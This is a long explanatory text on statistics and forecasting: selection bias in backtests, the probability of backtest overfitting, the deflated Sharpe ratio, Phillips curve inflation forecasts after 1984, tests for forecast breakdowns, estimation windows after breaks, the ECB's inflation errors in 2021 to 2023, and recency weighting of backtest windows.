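Suppose a forecaster compares 20 models that are equally good. Each has a true error of 10, and the backtest measures it with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. Every score is right on average, but the forecaster picks the model with the lowest one. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 20 lies on average 1.867 standard deviations below the true value, so the winner's expected score is

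$$10 - 1.867 \times 0.5 \approx 9.07.$$

In use, the winner's error will average 10, because it is no better than the other 19 models. The gap of 0.93 is entirely due to luck, and would be the same in a rolling-origin evaluation without leakage.

The table shows how the winner's expected score changes with the number of models and the length of the backtest. Quadrupling the data halves the noise if the errors are independent.

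| Models tried | Expected best score, noise 0.5 | Expected best score, noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 9.42 | 9.71 |
| 20 | 9.07 | 9.53 |
| 100 | 8.75 | 9.37 |
| 1,000 | 8.38 | 9.19 |

The bias grows quickly at first and then slowly. Trying 20 models instead of one adds 0.93, and trying another 980 adds only 0.69. Li gives an upper limit on the bias of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ models with noise $\sigma$, which is 1.22 for the 20 models.

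The bias is smaller when the models are similar, because noise that affects all the scores equally cannot change which model is selected. If every pair of scores in the example had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would halve to 0.47.

Choosing by backtest still helps if the models really differ. Suppose their true errors vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the noise in the backtest scores. The winner's expected score is then 8.68, and its true error averages 9.34. The forecaster gains 0.66 over picking a model at random, half the 1.32 improvement in the backtest score.

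Selection also makes leaks worse. Li points out that if some candidates exploit a leak more than others, the search tends to pick the one that exploits it most.

### Good results from worthless strategies

Traders usually judge a strategy by its annual Sharpe ratio, which is its return per unit of risk. If a strategy's true ratio is zero, the ratio measured over $y$ years of data varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$.

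In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated how good the best of several worthless strategies will look in a backtest. With one year of data and 10 independent strategies, the expected best annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.5. With five years of data, 45 strategies are enough for an expected best ratio of 1.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) tests a trading rule on 1,000 days of prices from a random walk. The rule buys or sells on a certain day of each month, holds the position for a set number of days and exits early if the loss passes a limit. The best of 8,800 combinations of these settings had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search put the probability that the true ratio was below zero at less than 1%, although the prices had no pattern to exploit.

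*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) tested larger searches on simulated data with no signal. With 1,000 configurations, the winner's test statistic was typically about five times as large on the data used for the search as on later data. Chance alone explains this ratio, because the largest of 1,000 independent statistics is typically about 3.4 standard errors from zero, and a single new one about 0.67.

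The obvious remedy is to score the winning strategy on data not used to choose it. This worked in those simulations, where the winner's later score stayed at the level of chance however many configurations competed. In practice, a holdout is hard to keep clean. Bailey and colleagues note that if the data are public, the researcher has probably used them already, and that anyone with experience knows roughly how markets behaved in the held-out years. If the strategy fails on the holdout and the researcher tries another strategy on it, the holdout becomes part of the search. Li cites work by Dwork and others showing that analysts can reuse a holdout safely if they see results from it only through a mechanism that limits how much each result reveals. Another option is to wait for new data. Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next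 six months of data.

### Quantopian's 888 strategies

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), a study by Quantopian staff, compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later results.

The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The volatility of a strategy's returns and its largest loss from a peak were better predictors. A machine-learning model that combined many backtest features explained 17% of the variation for strategies it had not trained on.

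The relationship is weak partly because the test period was short. Over six months, a measured annual Sharpe ratio has noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect measure of skill would explain only 11% of the variation in six-month results. The low figure therefore does not prove that the strategies were overfitted.

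Stronger evidence of selection comes from the number of backtests. Wiecki and colleagues found that the more backtests an author had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. Selection would produce this pattern, but authors may also have run more backtests on weak ideas that needed more adjustment.

### Published predictors before and after publication

Academic finance researchers run a similar search on a larger scale, testing many company characteristics that might predict stock returns. Journals mostly publish the ones that seem to work. When the returns from trading on these characteristics later shrink, selection may be responsible, but traders who read the papers may also have competed the profits away.

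McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used two dates to separate selection bias from traders' reactions to published research. They rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies and, for each one, formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest. Selection bias should disappear when the original study's data end, because later returns had no influence on which predictors the journals published. Traders' reactions should come mostly after publication, on average 56 months later.

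| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with itself, so they differ slightly from the declines in average returns. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on selection bias, because some traders probably learned of the predictors before publication, so the remaining 32 percentage points are a lower limit on the effect of publication. The monthly return fell by 0.337 percentage points, of which selection explains at most 0.150. The rest is distribution shift, which the research itself may have caused.

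Other results fit this explanation. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks that the portfolios held, and returns were lower for predictors that involved large, easily traded stocks. When McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the others in the same month, returns were still 53% lower after publication, so a general decline in such profits, for instance because trading became cheaper, does not account for the drop.

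Before publication, returns in the first 12 months after the sample were about the same as within it, and fell by more than 0.20 points only in the months after that. If the 26% drop were all selection bias, it should have come immediately. McLean and Pontiff acknowledge that one year of data per predictor is limited evidence, but the pattern suggests that selection may account for less than their upper limit.

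The predictors that looked best in the original studies also declined the most afterwards. Selection could explain this, since the highest returns probably contain the most luck, but so could traders putting more money into the most profitable predictors. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that, among published stock strategies, the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variance in how much Sharpe ratios fell, and that the loss grew by five percentage points with each later year. The cause is again unclear, since newer strategies may have come from wider searches, or traders may have copied them faster.

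### The probability of backtest overfitting

McLean and Pontiff needed years of later returns. Bailey and colleagues wanted to detect selection bias from the backtests alone. Their probability of backtest overfitting is the probability that the strategy with the best backtest will rank in the lower half of all the candidates on other data. They estimate it with an algorithm called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

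1. Put the returns of all $N$ strategies in a table, with one column per strategy and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16, keeping the days in order within each block.
3. Pick half of the blocks and find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank that strategy against the others on the remaining blocks, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, and divide the rank by $N+1$.
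5. Repeat this for every possible choice of half the blocks. The estimate is the share of choices in which the result of step 4 is one half or less.

Sixteen blocks can be split in half in 12,870 ways, so a single price history gives thousands of trials. The method needs only the strategies' returns, so it works even when their rules are secret.

For the 8,800 seasonal rules on a random walk, the estimated probability of overfitting was 55%, so choosing the best backtest was no better than picking a rule at random. Bailey and colleagues then added a real monthly pattern to another random walk. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 from pure noise, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. They mention that strategies are customarily rejected when this probability is above 5%, a limit that would have ruled out the real pattern too.

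The estimate depends on a complete record of every strategy tried. If a researcher leaves out the strategies that failed, the winner is ranked against the wrong group, and adding strategies that were bound to fail makes the winner look better than it is. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies found by language models, logs every trial automatically and requires a column in the table for each.

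The estimate can be high even when every candidate would make money. If the candidates are all similarly good, the winner's rank on other data is mostly chance. The estimate can also be low for bad strategies, because if every candidate uses the same leaked input, the best one may stay ahead on every block. Like any other way of splitting the data, the method misses a regime change that comes later. It also stops being a fair check if the researcher uses it to guide the search.

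Half of the splits also choose a strategy on mostly later blocks and test it on mostly earlier ones. This does not matter if returns have the same distribution throughout, but if the distribution drifts, the estimate partly reflects choices that no trader could have made at the time.

### Correcting the Sharpe ratio for the number of trials

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed, keeps the winner's measured ratio but compares it with a higher bar than zero. The bar is the ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would reach on average:

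$$b = s\left[0.423\,z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+0.577\,z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured ratios, $z(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, and $e \approx 2.718$. The number 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, rounded, and 0.423 is one minus it. The part in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of $N$ independent normal values. For 20 strategies it gives 1.90, close to the exact 1.867. The next step is to divide the winner's lead over the bar by its standard error $u$. If $r$ is the winner's measured ratio per day and $T$ is the number of days, then

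$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1-g\,r+\tfrac{1}{4}(k-1)\,r^2}{T-1}}.$$

This standard error allows for returns that are lopsided (skewness $g$) or have many extreme values (kurtosis $k$, which is 3 for a normal distribution). The deflated ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $(r-b)/u$. A value near 1 means luck in the search is unlikely to explain the winner's ratio.

Suppose the best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,000 trading days, and its returns are normally distributed. The table shows how the assessment of this strategy depends on the number of trials.

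| Independent trials | Annual Sharpe ratio to beat | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

The formula assumes that the trials are many and independent and that their measured ratios are normally distributed, as *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) explains. Trials in real searches are rarely independent, because researchers mostly try variations on the same idea. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) found that about 100 trials in automated searches for trading strategies amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones by one measure and 10 to 32 by another. In the example above, counting 7 trials instead of 100 raises the deflated ratio from 0.67 to 0.94, so whether a strategy passes can depend on how the trials are counted.

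Counting every trial is the cautious choice, but it can make the test impossible to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials when it evaluated its main strategies on 139 days of data. For one strategy, the bar was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of the strategies came near it. Most of the logged trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, such as a model's prediction loss, so they were not the rival trading strategies that the formula is meant to count. On the other hand, no log includes the trials that other researchers ran on the same prices before publishing the ideas a new search starts from.

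The deflated ratio is also not an estimate of what the winner will earn. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) treats that as a separate problem and estimates the true ratio of the strategy with the highest measured ratio, which may not be the best strategy. In the earlier example of models that really differ, this would mean estimating 9.34 for the model that scored 8.68.

### A wider search before a regime change

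These corrections correct only for luck, and they assume that the future resembles the past. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (Xue, 2026) tested what happens when a forecaster searches widely and the relationships in the data then change.

The difficulty arises when two inputs have always moved together. Suppose an outcome depends on two inputs, each with a variance of 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. If a model's weights on the inputs are wrong by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, its mean squared error rises by

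$$\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2+2\rho\,\Delta_1\Delta_2.$$

A model that gives one input 0.5 too much weight and the other 0.5 too little has an extra error of $0.5(1-\rho)$. If the correlation in the past was 0.95, this extra error is only 0.025, which a backtest could easily miss. If the correlation later changes to −0.75, the extra error rises to 0.875, 35 times as much. A backtest on more data from the old regime would estimate the 0.025 more precisely, but it could not show that the error would grow when the correlation changed.

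Xue built an artificial series of 14,400 steps in which the inputs move together at first and later stop doing so. The experiment compared 96 configurations of four neural-network designs, varying settings such as the length of history used and whether the network received additional inputs. Each configuration was trained on an early period and backtested on a later stretch of the same regime. To measure the effect of searching more configurations, Xue drew random groups of them, chose the one with the best backtest in each group, and repeated this 1,000 times for each group size.

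As the search grew from 1 to 96 configurations, the winner's average backtest error fell from 0.068 to 0.0375. Its error after the shift fell from 0.760 to 0.606 with 16 configurations, as the search weeded out poor models, and then rose to 0.633 with all 96. Some configurations of another design had a slightly worse backtest error than the overall winner (0.0446) but a much lower error after the shift (0.2621). Across all 96, the rank correlation between the two errors was 0.077, which is indistinguishable from zero.

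The winner's error rose by about 0.595 after the shift, and luck explains little of that increase. Even if the winner had been no better than the average configuration in the old regime, luck would account for only about 0.03 of it, the difference between 0.068 and 0.0375. Almost all the rest is distribution shift. Searching more widely also did little harm. Going from 16 to 96 configurations raised the later error by 0.027, and the final winner still did better than a configuration picked at random.

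The larger loss came because the backtest could not identify the models that would perform well after the change. But the comparison with 0.2621 overstates what a forecaster could have achieved, because Xue picked those configurations after seeing the results of the shift.

The pattern was similar for German electricity prices from 2012 to 2017, when wind and solar output grew strongly. With all 96 configurations in the search, the winner's error was 0.284 in the backtest and 0.399 after the shift. Xue's own model had an error of 0.177. It is based on the assumption that prices follow demand minus wind and solar output, which held throughout the period. It also adds a learned correction, which shrinks when the inputs move outside the range of the training data. In a separate comparison, the model's average error after the shift was 0.178 with this safeguard and 0.424 without it.

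Xue recommends choosing such a structure before running the backtest and then using the backtest to check it, instead of searching for whatever scores best. That works only if the forecaster picks a relationship that will still hold after the change. Xue knew how the artificial series was generated, and for the German prices, the known physics of the power market suggested which relationship to use. Someone forecasting stock returns has much less knowledge to guide that choice.

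## Inflation forecasts when the economy changed

Inflation forecasters have documented how their models performed during two large changes in the data. In the mid-1980s, American inflation became much steadier, and models began to forecast less accurately than simple benchmarks they had previously beaten. From 2021 to 2023, European inflation rose far above the forecasts and then fell back.

### The Phillips curve after 1984

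The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low and fall when unemployment is high. In the 1990s, most economists considered it useful for forecasting. Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared three sets of Phillips curve forecasts, including the Federal Reserve Board's own, with a naïve forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. Over 15 years, none of the three was more accurate than the naïve forecast. The Phillips curve forecasts also predicted changes in inflation no better than a coin flip.

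The Phillips curve's reputation for forecasting inflation came from earlier data. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, ran a rolling-origin backtest with an expanding window and split the results at 1984. The table shows mean squared errors for four-quarter forecasts, divided by those of an autoregression that uses only past inflation, so values below 1 are better than this benchmark. The last column is calculated from the other two as an average weighted by the length of each period.

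| Forecast | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naïve | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Phillips curve, unemployment | 0.88 | 1.48 | 0.96 |
| Phillips curve, capacity utilization | 0.79 | 1.35 | 0.87 |
| Phillips curve, GDP growth | 0.93 | 1.23 | 0.97 |

After 1984, the naïve forecast's mean squared error was 40% lower than that of the Phillips curve with unemployment. Yet a forecaster in 2004 who averaged squared errors over all the windows would have chosen the Phillips curve. The benchmark's squared errors were about nine times as large before 1984, so those 56 quarters account for 86% of its total squared error over 140 quarters. Averaging the two periods' ratios to the benchmark, weighted by length, would have favored the naïve forecast, at 0.96 against 1.24 for the Phillips curve.

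The Phillips curve's typical error fell from about 1.77 percentage points to 0.75, but the benchmark's fell further, from 1.89 to 0.62. A backtest on 1970–1983 would have overstated the later error of every model in the table and still led a forecaster to choose the wrong one.

These comparisons are imprecise. Stock and Watson note that the standard errors of the four-quarter ratios can range from 0.05 to 0.20, and Clark and McCracken argue that the statistical case against the Phillips curve is not conclusive. The backtest also used data revised through May 2005, which forecasters at the time did not have.

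Stock and Watson explain much of the reversal by splitting inflation $\pi_t$ into a slowly moving trend $\tau_t$ and passing noise $\eta_t$:

$$\pi_t = \tau_t + \eta_t, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The standard deviation of the trend's quarterly shocks, $\varepsilon_t$, fell from 0.91 points before 1984 to 0.26 afterwards, while the standard deviation of the noise barely changed (0.66 and 0.61). The model's best forecast is a weighted average of past inflation, in which the value from $j$ quarters before the latest has weight $(1-\theta)\theta^j$. When the trend is steadier, the latest quarter is less informative about future inflation, so $\theta$ is higher. The estimate of $\theta$ rose from about 0.25 to about 0.65, which cut the latest quarter's weight from about 75% to about 35%.

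The naïve forecast always averages inflation over the last four quarters. That adapted too slowly for the 1970s but was close to ideal for the calmer period. Phillips curve models, which add unemployment or another measure of activity to an autoregression, suffered because the autoregression no longer fitted well and economic activity varied less. If unemployment has the same effect on inflation but moves half as much, it explains only a quarter as much of the variance in inflation. The error in estimating that effect can then outweigh the benefit of including unemployment.

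A past regime can also return. Nelson and Schwert fitted a simple model of past inflation to data from 1953 to 1971. It forecast badly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, then very well once the trend's shocks returned to their earlier size. A forecaster who judged it on the 1970s would have discarded it just before it became useful again. Stock and Watson therefore advise against any model with fixed parameters, including the naïve forecast. They suggest re-estimating $\theta$ on the last ten years of data, or using a model that lets the size of the shocks change.

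They do not fully explain why inflation became steadier. Better monetary policy is the obvious explanation, but they also mention changes in the structure of the economy and in the shocks that hit it. The San Francisco Fed (2002) suggested that the Phillips curve was unstable because a new monetary policy had changed people's expectations, or because shifts in the workforce or in productivity had altered the link between unemployment and prices.

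### Why a shift in the mean does the most damage

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued that some changes hurt forecasts much more than others. The worst, according to their work as Rossi (2019) summarizes it in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, are location shifts, in which the long-run mean of a series moves. Suppose inflation follows

$$y_t = \mu + \beta(x_{t-1}-\kappa) + \varepsilon_t,$$

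where $\mu$ is its mean, $x$ is unemployment and $\kappa$ is the mean of unemployment. If $\beta$ changes to $\beta^*$, the forecast error gains a term $(\beta^*-\beta)(x_{t-1}-\kappa)$. This is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averages zero. If $\mu$ changes to $\mu^*$, every forecast misses by an extra $\mu^*-\mu$ in the same direction until the forecaster revises the estimate of the mean.

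Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 points for the noise and 1 point for unemployment. If $\beta$ goes from −0.5 to zero, so that unemployment no longer affects inflation, the mean squared error doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. If instead mean inflation goes from 2% to 5%, the error rises from 0.25 to 9.25.

If a model omits a relevant variable but the process stays the same, its backtest error already includes the effect of the omission, and later errors will be similar. But even a model that described the past perfectly will fail after a location shift (a change in the series' average). Models that pull forecasts back toward the average are especially vulnerable, because they keep forecasting a return to the old one.

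Averaging forecast errors over past windows can hide a location shift that has already happened. Suppose inflation jumps from 2% to 5% just before the last four of 40 quarterly windows, and the model does not adapt. The average squared error over all 40 windows is 1.15, about an eighth of the 9.25 since the jump.

Averages of signed errors can mislead even more, because positive and negative errors cancel. Rossi examined two-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts by Federal Reserve staff and by the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a poll of American economists. Both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test over the whole period detected no systematic errors (p = 0.81 for the Fed and 0.80 for the survey). When Rossi repeated the test in rolling windows and compared the largest result with a stricter threshold to account for the repeated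 testing, both sets of forecasts failed.

### Tests for a breakdown

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as a model forecasting significantly worse than its fit to past data would suggest. For each forecast, they calculate a surprise loss,

$$S_{t+h} = L_{t+h} - \bar{L}_t,$$

where $L_{t+h}$ is the forecast's loss, such as its squared error, and $\bar{L}_t$ is the model's average loss on the data used to fit it at origin $t$. If $\bar{S}$ is the average surprise over $n$ forecasts, the test statistic is

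$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{S}}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ allows for correlation between losses and for the way the fitting window moves. A value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level.

Some surprise is normal even in a stable economy, because a model's errors tend to be smaller on the data used to fit it than on new data. For a linear regression with $k$ coefficients, $m$ observations and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected surprise is about $2k\sigma^2/m$. With five coefficients and 60 observations, that is 17% of the noise variance. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this amount. The rest can come from a change in the relationships or from noisier data. Noisier data alone would not make the model's point forecasts wrong, but the forecaster should widen the range around them.

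The test needs forecasts from after the break, usually many. Suppose a model's forecast errors are independent and normal, and its first 40 quarterly forecasts have an average squared error of 1, the same as on its long fitting sample. If its average squared error then doubles, the statistic will typically pass 1.645 only after about 30 more quarters. If it quadruples, this takes about 14 quarters. Early on, a few bad quarters barely change the average and could easily be due to chance.

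Giacomini and Rossi found that Phillips curve forecasts of American inflation broke down while Paul Volcker led the Federal Reserve, from 1979 to 1987, but not under his successor, Alan Greenspan. The Phillips curve still did poorly after 1984 because its errors had shrunk less than those of a benchmark. The test counts only errors that are larger than expected, so these smaller errors did not register as a breakdown.

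Using the figures available to policymakers at the time, Giacomini and Rossi found strong evidence of forecast breakdown at the one-year horizon. With revised figures, they found some evidence at one month but none at longer horizons. But the two datasets cover different years, so the revisions may not explain the whole difference.

*Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) proposed two other tests for changes in relative accuracy. The Fluctuation test, which suits gradual changes, averages the difference between two models' squared errors over a rolling window of forecasts and divides the average by its standard error. It detects a difference in accuracy if the largest value over all windows exceeds a threshold that allows for the number of windows examined. The One-Time Reversal test looks for a single large switch by trying each possible date and checking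 whether the models were equally accurate both before and after it. The date with the strongest result is the estimate of when the switch happened.

Rossi applied the Fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. Over the full period from 1973, a random walk was slightly more accurate than a model based on the difference in interest rates, with mean squared errors of 0.0245 and 0.0249. In rolling windows, the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards, a temporary advantage that the full-period average does not show.

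Both tests are more informative about the past than the present. In Rossi's version, each window is centered on the date it describes, so with a 40-quarter window the latest result describes conditions about five years before the sample ends. A shorter window would respond faster, but its average would be noisier and the test's false-alarm rate less reliable. Rossi notes that instability is easier to detect in hindsight than at the end of the sample, where forecasters most need to know about it.

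### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that fitting a model only on data from after a known break is often not the best choice. Data from before the break bias the estimate toward the old regime, but they also reduce its noise.

Suppose a series has noise with variance 1, its mean shifted by 0.5, and there are 10 observations since the shift. If the forecaster estimates the new mean by averaging these with $n$ older ones, the expected squared error of the estimate is

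$$\left(\frac{0.5\,n}{n+10}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n+10}.$$

| Older observations | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.067 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.113 |
| 40 | 0.160 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

Up to six older observations improve the estimate, and three are best. The benefit is small because the forecast error also includes the next value's own noise. In this example, the expected squared error is 1.100 without older data, 1.090 with three older observations (about 1% lower) and 1.180 with 40 (about 7% higher).

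How much older data help depends on the size and age of the shift. If the mean moved by only 0.2, adding the 40 older observations would cut the squared error of the estimate from 0.100 to 0.046. If it moved by 0.5 but there were only two observations since the shift, adding the 40 older ones would halve the error, from 0.50 to 0.25. Old data are therefore most useful just after a break, when there are few newer observations.

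The noise in the old data also matters. If its variance had been 4 before the shift, adding five older observations would raise the error from 0.100 to 0.161. American forecasters faced this problem after 1984, because their older data came from a more turbulent economy. In the opposite case, where the noise increased at the break, Pesaran and Timmermann's theory supports using old data.

Forecasters rarely know when a break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest holding back the most recent observations, forecasting them with models fitted on windows of different lengths and choosing the length that forecasts best. Another option is to average the forecasts from all the lengths, which does not depend on finding the break. In their simulations, averaging worked well, especially for small breaks that were hard to detect. Researchers have since applied the same trade-off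 to weighting old backtest windows, for example with US earnings and flight delays.

### The surge of 2021 to 2023

In December 2021, staff of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks projected that euro area inflation would average 3.2% in 2022 and 1.8% in 2023. It averaged 8.4% and 5.4%. In Britain, inflation reached 11.1%, and central banks in a range of European countries made even larger errors, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer questions from the public.

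The ECB's staff had forecast well until then. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022), the first of several reviews, found that even the staff's projections for 2020 were fairly accurate despite the pandemic. The projections depend on assumptions about things such as energy prices, which staff take mainly from financial markets. Chahad and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the errors in 2021 and early 2022 to wrong assumptions, above all about energy.

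Eurosystem and ECB staff inflation projections became less accurate after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and improved at the end of that year. *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2023) found that other international institutions and private forecasters had underestimated euro-area inflation by similar amounts. By early 2024, errors were close to their pre-pandemic levels, according to *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections* (Chahad, Martínez Hernández and colleagues, 2024).

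These reviews support a common defense of backtesting, that no method can forecast some breaks, so a failed forecast does not prove the backtest was faulty. Past inflation data could not have revealed the invasion. The ECB (2024) says that several of the shocks went beyond anything in the historical record, which severely limited extrapolation from it. In a case like this, the backtest may have measured past error correctly, and the gap between that error and the later forecast error is almost entirely due to the change in the economy.

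The defense is strongest for the first errors after a shock. When forecasts keep missing in the same direction, forecasters have evidence they could use. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, found that the projections were somewhat rigid, particularly for inflation excluding energy and food, and that this rigidity may explain part of their occasional bias.

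A simple response to a change in the mean is an intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Suppose a series has noise with variance 1, and its mean rises by 3 for eight quarters and then returns to its old level for eight. A forecaster who always predicts the old mean has an average squared error of 5.5 over the 16 quarters. The correction lowers this to 3.1. But it also carries the noise from one quarter into the next, so in 16 calm quarters it would double the average squared error from 1 to 2. It doesn't help in the quarter when the mean first rises, and it causes another large miss when the mean falls back. Equal weights in an ensemble offer similar protection, and forecasters have debated their use with data from the ECB's survey.

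Errors from before the inflation surge were a poor guide to the size of later ones, but they may still have been useful for choosing between methods. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) evaluated the Bank of England's inflation forecasts and found that they were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. In the United States after 1984, by contrast, errors shrank and the ranking of the models changed.

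After the surge, the Bank of England commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke recommended that staff report significant errors and their sources, especially errors not caused by surprises in the standard assumptions. The Bank has since published such an evaluation, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

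One way to make that distinction is to rerun an old forecast with the energy prices that actually occurred. This would be leakage in a backtest, but in a review of past errors it separates the part due to the energy assumptions from the part due to the model and the forecasters' judgment. Only the second part gives the Bank a reason to change its model, though both affected people who relied on the forecast.

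## US earnings and flight delays: how much old backtest windows should count

In the inflation backtest, the large errors from before 1984 outweighed the later ones. Giving old windows less weight reduces this problem but makes the comparison noisier. Baranovski examines the trade-off with a mathematical bound, a simulation, and US data on earnings and flight delays.

### What the weights trade off

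The backtest uses a rolling origin with a sliding window. In window $k$, every candidate model trains on $h$ consecutive periods and then forecasts the next $m$, so a record of $T$ periods gives $K = T-h-m+1$ windows. The forecaster gives window $k$ a weight $w_k$, with the weights summing to one, and picks the candidate $\hat\lambda$ with the lowest weighted average score. The forecaster then refits that candidate on the latest $h$ periods and uses it on later data.

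Excess deployment error is the chosen candidate's error in that later period minus the error of the best candidate, $\lambda^\star$. Baranovski defines both errors for models fitted on unlimited data from the latest $h$ periods, so the excess measures only the error added by choosing the wrong candidate.

The bound assumes gradual drift. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Baranovski assumes that the distance between periods $t$ and $t'$ is at most $L|t-t'|^\alpha$, where $L$ and $\alpha$ are unknown constants. If no error exceeds $M$ and the forecaster fixes the weights before seeing the data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

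$$D(\hat\lambda)-D(\lambda^\star)\;\le\;\sum_k w_k\min\{M,\,M(q+u_k)\}+\sum_k w_k\min\{M,\,M(b_k+r_k)+e_k\}+M\,c\,\lVert w\rVert_2 .$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $q$ | Drift between the latest $h$ periods and the deployment period |
| $u_k$ | Drift between window $k$'s scored periods and the latest $h$ periods |
| $b_k$ | Drift between window $k$'s training periods and its scored periods |
| $r_k$ | Drift between window $k$'s training periods and the deployment period |
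| $e_k$ | Error from training on limited data in window $k$ |
| $c$ | Noise in the scores, which shrinks as the number of observations per period grows |

Only $u_k$ and $r_k$ grow with a window's age, so moving weight to recent windows lowers the two sums. But it also increases the norm, $\lVert w\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$, which is $1/\sqrt{K}$ for equal weights and 1 if a single window has all the weight.

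Between these extremes, Baranovski uses weights that shrink by a constant factor $\rho$ with each period of age. The half-life rule sets $\rho$ so that a window's weight halves every $h$ periods. The table compares four choices for a record of 160 periods with $h=5$ and $m=1$, which gives 155 windows.

| Weights | Average age of a window, in periods | Norm | Number of equally weighted windows with the same norm |
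|---|---|---|---|
| Latest window only ($\rho=0$) | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| $\rho=0.8$ | 4 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Half-life rule ($\rho=0.87$) | 6.7 | 0.26 | 14 |
| Equal weights ($\rho=1$) | 77 | 0.08 | 155 |

Equal weights work poorly on a long drifting record because most of its windows are old. If $L=0.02$ and $\alpha=1$, periods 50 or more apart may have nothing in common, and each window that old contributes the maximum, $M$, to both sums. With 500 periods, about nine tenths of the windows are that old. The bound is then at least $M$, which is uninformative because the excess error can never exceed $M$.

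In the two real records, the bound's noise terms alone were about 200 times the excess error that Baranovski measured. The bound is therefore too loose to prove that equal weights lead to bad choices, and is useful only for showing which way to move the weights.

### A simulated record with steady drift

The simulation has four inputs and four candidate models, each using one input. Input 4 is the most useful in the last 10 periods, input 3 from 10 to 30 periods back, input 2 from 30 to 50, and input 1 before that. Each period has ten observations.

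As Baranovski added older history, equal weights led to input 1, the worst candidate, being chosen more often. With $\rho=0.8$, the excess error stayed flat. Using only the latest window also kept it flat, but about three times higher, because input 1 or 2 sometimes looked best by chance in a single window of ten observations. With only 10 periods of history, the excess error was 0.023 for equal weights and 0.066 for the latest window.

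With 160 periods, every $\rho$ below 1 beat equal weights, and values of 0.7 to 0.8 did best. At $\rho=0.9$, the backtest still selected input 3 a third of the time because that input had been the best in earlier windows. The simulation favors recent windows because its old data never become relevant again.

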